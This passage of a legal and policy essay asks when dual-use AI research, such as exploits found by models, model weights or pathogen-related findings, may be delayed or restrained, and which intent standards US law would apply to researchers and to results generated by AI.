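Rediscovery further weakens the case for restriction. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who found that AI agents could locate a flaw from a rough description before the public fix was available. Removing the dangerous details from a paper on an unpatched flaw may then no longer protect anyone, because the remaining hint is enough to find the flaw. Whole capabilities spread more slowly, but GLM-5.3 arrived within about five months of Mythos Preview.

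A few months of secrecy can still do a lot of good if somebody uses them, even when others later rediscover the finding. Over those five months, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is Anthropic's own account of its programme, and the flaws found were not necessarily repaired.

### Do defenders have time?

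Brandeis asked whether there is time for discussion before the harm comes. His question still makes sense for technical findings if other forms of defence take the place of discussion. The rule would then permit a delay when publication would let attackers act before defenders could patch, screen or prepare, and only for as long as the defenders need.

Put as simple arithmetic, the shortest safe delay is

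D − A

where D is the time that defenders need after somebody warns them privately, and A is the time that a capable attacker needs after publication. If A is larger than D, the laboratory can publish at once. If Mozilla needs 19 days to ship a repair and an attacker needs two days to write an attack, the delay should be about 17 days. Rediscovery sets an upper limit, because once other people have found and published the same result, further secrecy achieves very little.

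Under Holmes's 1919 test, a harm six months away looks less present than one six days away, but under this rule the later harm may be the better reason for delay if the defence against it takes a year. The laboratory can also check how long a defence will take, since a software maker can say when a repair will be ready. The rule still needs Brandeis's requirement that the harm be serious, or it would delay papers about trivial bugs.

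It works well for software flaws. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to repair 271 of them in Firefox, and The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that a flaw has no value to an attacker once it is fixed. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they needed only one gap, and it hopes that cheap discovery will end this. That hope may be premature, because Ament's team still broke into six versions of Firefox, the most recent ones partly through an unpublished flaw.

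With model weights, it is hard to decide whose defences count. Xiao and colleagues report that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's computers and forces a restart on day 11. Z.ai's two-week delay was therefore long enough for many organisations to install existing repairs, but almost certainly too short for anyone to develop thousands of new ones. Some medical devices and factory controllers may go unrepaired for years. A developer who waited for them would never release anything, and the wait would not protect those devices anyway, since rivals would publish a similar model in about half a year. A delay of a few months, long enough to repair widely used software, is probably the most this rule can justify.

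In biology, how the rule applies depends on the defence. In the case of Microsoft's redesigned toxins, improving the DNA screening software took months. A vaccine could take far longer, and its makers could not begin without some of the dangerous information, so giving them private access fits the rule better than total secrecy. If nobody needs the information for defence, as with the list of toxic molecules, a laboratory can withhold it indefinitely with almost no downside.

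A US court could not simply adopt this rule for a prior restraint, because the Pentagon Papers standard requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A request to hold back a working attack on hospital software for three weeks, while the maker finishes a repair, would perhaps have the best chance of meeting that standard, and a request to suppress a pathogen design until a vaccine exists would have a much smaller chance.

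General training methods are the hardest case for the restated rule, because there is usually no particular defender to warn and no repair to wait for. If the defender is society as a whole, which needs time to prepare for more capable AI, D could be two years or fifty, and officials would be guessing much as they did about communism. A laboratory would do better to publish such a method unless it can name the defence it is waiting for and say roughly when that defence will be ready. People who think no defence against superhuman AI is possible will reject this advice, because they consider D infinite.

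## What the author must intend: the test applied to AI researchers

Holmes never settled what a speaker must intend or know before the government may punish him. American criminal law usually distinguishes four states of mind, and the one the test requires largely determines which researchers a prosecutor could charge.

| State of mind | What it means | A researcher who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm to happen | Posts a pathogen design in the hope of an epidemic |
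| Knowledge | Is practically certain that it will happen | Sends the design to someone who has explained his plan to use it |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and goes ahead | Publishes a flaw in hospital software the day after its maker asks for three weeks to repair it |
| Negligence | Overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | Publishes the same flaw without considering who uses the software |

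Most researchers who publish dual-use papers want to advance science or warn defenders, and they know that some stranger may misuse the result. They don't have the purpose of causing harm. They usually don't have knowledge in the legal sense either, because that requires practical certainty that harm will follow, and they know only that it might. Whether they are reckless depends on the size of the risk and on how good their reasons were for taking it.

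Knowledge that harm will follow is hard to define when the audience is large. Attackers exploit about 0.8% of newly disclosed software flaws, by Rapid7's count. Someone who publishes one flaw can therefore expect that it won't be exploited, while someone who publishes a thousand can be almost certain that attackers will exploit about eight, without knowing which. It would be odd to treat the second person as a worse kind of wrongdoer when each of their publications is no more dangerous than the first person's.

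Courts require different states of mind for different kinds of speech. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, lists purpose for incitement, at least recklessness for libelling a public official, and negligence for libelling a private person. The Supreme Court has never decided which state of mind to require for accurate technical information that a scientist publishes to the general public.

### Too few researchers or too many

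If the intent requirement means purpose, as it does in the federal law on bomb-making instructions, almost no AI researcher meets it. Purpose is a good guide to who deserves prison, but it is nearly worthless as a publication policy because a laboratory whose staff all meant well would approve everything.

Judges could instead let juries infer intent from a publication's likely effects, as they did with Debs's speech and the *Abrams* leaflets. That would expose nearly everyone who publishes a dual-use finding to prosecution, since calling a finding dual-use concedes that the author foresees a harmful use. "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" had to describe the danger, because its purpose was to warn that drug-discovery software could design nerve agents. A prosecutor could present that warning to a jury as evidence of intent. Other authors would soon learn to leave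 such warnings out, and defenders would be worse off.

### Recklessness and the stalker's messages

The Supreme Court chose a middle position for threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. One message told her that "staying in cyber life is going to kill you". She became frightened enough to cancel concerts. A Colorado jury convicted him of stalking under a standard that depended on how a reasonable person would react, regardless of what Counterman understood.

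The Court set that judgment aside. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the state had to prove the defendant was somewhat aware that his words were threatening, and that recklessness was enough. She worried that lawful speakers would keep quiet because they or a court might misjudge how others would take their words, or because they could not afford a trial. Requiring proof of the speaker's state of mind discourages less lawful speech, though it also lets some guilty speakers escape conviction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for threats in general. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, would have required no such proof, reasoning that neither the value of a threat nor the injury it can do depends on what the speaker had in mind.

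Kagan's concern about frightened speakers applies to research at least as well as to angry messages. A young scientist unsure whether a paper might lead to a prosecution will probably drop it. Kagan's rule is harder to apply to research. Threats were already outside the First Amendment, and the Court was adding a further condition for punishing them. No such exception exists for dangerous technical information, and Calvert (2023), in *Counterman v. Colorado*, notes that these exceptions typically evolve over decades. Counterman also only had to be aware of how his words would strike the reader, while a researcher would have to predict what strangers will do months later. Barrett's objection is stronger here too, since a pathogen design works equally well whatever its author was thinking.

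Another problem with a recklessness standard is that a jury would have to estimate the chance that a paper leads to a pandemic, and it would be no better at this than a judge. To decide whether a risk was "substantial and unjustifiable", the jury has to weigh the expected harm against the value of the publication, as in Learned Hand's formula. It also has to decide whether the author was aware of the risk.

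Recklessness works much better as a standard when the author skipped a definite precaution. In the hospital example, the jury can ask whether the author knew that the maker wanted three weeks, and whether there was a good reason to ignore the request, such as evidence that attackers were already using the flaw. It doesn't have to estimate anything remote. A legislature could similarly punish people only for knowingly breaking a stated waiting period. A US court might still strike down that law, because the government rarely succeeds in punishing the publication of true, lawfully obtained information. A laboratory could already make the same rule a condition of employment.

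### Helping strangers commit crimes

A researcher can also be accused of assisting whoever misuses the work. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a member of the Islamic State killed Nawras Alassaf in an Istanbul nightclub. His family sued Twitter and other social media companies under a law that makes people liable for aiding terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the Islamic State had used the companies' services.

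The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing, as quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* adds that the help must go to a particular wrongful act, and that general support for a criminal enterprise is not enough. Under that reading, a developer who posts model weights publicly would normally not be liable, because the developer has no particular attack in mind and often doesn't know who has downloaded the files.

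This protection has limits. A client note by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts consider how knowing the assistance was together with how substantial it was, so weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other. Publishing a working attack on a power grid would be very substantial assistance, and a plaintiff could argue that fairly weak evidence of knowledge should then be enough. The Court was also reluctant to hold anyone liable for mere inaction, but publishing is an affirmative act. Finally, the justices were interpreting a statute on lawsuits for damages and did not hold that the First Amendment requires this much protection, so Congress could pass a broader law, though courts might strike it down.

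In March 2026 the Court was stricter still about intent. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were copying music illegally. The Court required proof that the provider intended the copying, which a plaintiff can show only if the provider induced it or offered a service tailored to it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). "Mere knowledge" that customers will misuse the service is not enough (opinion quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed liability too far (Knobbe Martens, *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*).

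*Cox* is a copyright case, but its idea of tailoring would be useful for AI because outsiders can check it. They can look at what a developer trained a model to do, how it advertised the model and whether it removed the refusals, without guessing at anyone's desires. A model built for breaking into computers would suggest that its developer intended harm, while a general model would not. Tailoring is decent evidence of a developer's intentions but poor evidence of danger. Moonshot AI could point out that it removed the hacking exercises from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, yet the released model was still good at writing attacks.

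Another middle position requires knowledge of a particular recipient's plan. This is easy to defend when a scientist answers an email from a man who has said whom he wants to poison. For AI models it creates a bad incentive. A company that runs a closed model may learn from a customer's questions that he is preparing an attack, and could then be held liable, while a company that releases its weights to everyone learns nothing about its users. The rule would therefore fall mainly on developers who watch for misuse, and the easiest way to comply would be to stop watching. A legislature that adopted it would also need to impose a separate duty to monitor.

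### When the government wants to stop the paper

Intent matters much less for a prior restraint, because the Pentagon Papers standard concerns only the damage from disclosure. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research but think commercial research may get less protection, so a researcher's employer could matter more than their intent.

A judge might still treat intent as evidence of how great the danger is or whether an order is needed. An author who has advertised a result on a forum for criminals makes misuse more likely, much as Schenck's mailing list did. An author who has offered to delay publication or leave out a method gives the judge reason to think a milder measure would work.

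Once a judge has forbidden publication, however, state of mind matters again, because someone who publishes anyway can be punished for contempt of court if they knew about the order. Nobody has to prove that the author wanted, expected or even considered any harm. The same is true under a licensing law that punishes release without a permit. Restraints therefore appeal to officials who worry about well-meaning scientists, and courts have good reason to demand so much before granting one.

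### Results that a model found

All of this assumes that a person had the idea. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra), with very little human intellectual input. The three then checked the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

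A better way to plan a cable network will not hurt anyone. But suppose the AI model had found a way to make a virus more transmissible, and three biologists had checked the design and published it. The relevant intent would be theirs, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the idea came from the model. Like a person who passes on a stranger's bomb recipe, they would have understood what the design did and decided to release it.

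Scientists already seem to accept responsibility for the accuracy of work done with AI. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits its underlying ideas to discussions with an AI model and says the human authors verified everything. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) was written with help from four AI models, and its authors "take full responsibility" for the content.

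The intent test is harder to apply when nobody has understood the work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, although software had formally checked some of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, could not read one paper without AI help.

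People can often recognise a dangerous result from its statement alone. A fast method for breaking common encryption, for example, would alarm everyone who read the paper's title. But if a company released a long proof that nobody had read, with a hazardous technique on page 60, it would have neither purpose nor knowledge, and might not even have been aware of a specific risk. If it wasn't aware, it could be held liable only for negligence, the least demanding standard and the one courts would be most reluctant to use against speech. Under any higher standard, a company would be safer from liability if its staff didn't read what they published.

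AI agents put more distance between what a person intends and what gets published. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man who gives an agent a broad political goal and lets it choose the targets, write the posts and decide where to publish them. A biologist could likewise tell an agent to study how a virus spreads and post whatever it finds. She would have intended the project without choosing to publish that particular result. At a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the maker of a system, the company that deploys it and the designer of its safety rules may all be different, and asked which of them should be liable. None of them would necessarily have seen the biologist's result before the agent posted it.

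### Whether speech needs a human intention

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech under the First Amendment requires a person who means to communicate something. They mention a federal court's remark that a talking cat named Blackie had no free speech rights. Black cloth, they write, is speech when a student wears it as an armband to protest against a war, but not when it lies in scraps on a factory floor. They think general-purpose models intend nothing, and that developers intend no particular answer and usually disclaim the answers. On their view, the output is not speech, so readers have no First Amendment right to receive it.

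Others reach the same result differently. Austin and Levy ask in *Speech Certainty* (2025) whether a speaker knows what he is saying as he says it. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no one with constitutional rights is communicating.

The usual reply is that the First Amendment protects audiences as well as speakers. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that restrictions on AI may raise serious problems whenever they affect human speakers or readers. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, consider the developers' own rights a hard question, but think the users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the right to receive ideas from any source, and at the September panel he observed that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights but his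 readers do. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) compares models to corporations, whose speech the Supreme Court has long protected. Atkinson and his co-authors answer that corporations consist of people and models do not, which seems right, but their answer to the argument about readers is weaker.

Part of their case is also out of date. They claimed that models cannot make significant innovations, and concluded that protecting model output would do little for the discovery of truth. But the spanning-tree algorithm is a significant innovation, and scientists would clearly lose something if a government could keep such results from them. That doesn't refute the argument about intention, but it does mean that more would be lost by accepting it than they thought.

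Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot, a federal judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The case settled in January 2026.

The dispute matters less than it seems for dangerous findings, because Atkinson and his co-authors accept that the First Amendment protects what people do with a model's output. If they are right, the government could, without proving that anyone meant harm, order a company to stop its chatbot from giving out a pathogen design, but a scientist's paper containing the design would keep its full protection.

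Much would then depend on what it takes for a person to adopt a machine's text. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) defines adoption as knowingly putting the words forward as one's own, and shows that no existing tool can detect it. Software can sometimes tell whether a text resembles a model's writing, and a credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but neither proves that the person has adopted the text. She fears that governments would settle for checking identities, which would burden everyone who writes anonymously. Someone who wanted protection for a dangerous design could also sign it as their own.

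A laboratory can avoid the puzzle by requiring more than a signature before it releases a result. A named person would have to understand the result well enough to say what a malicious reader might do with it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to hold back many of its 372 results in October, and mathematicians would have waited longer for proofs that are almost certainly harmless. The rule makes more sense for biology and computer security, where an unread page is more likely to contain something dangerous.
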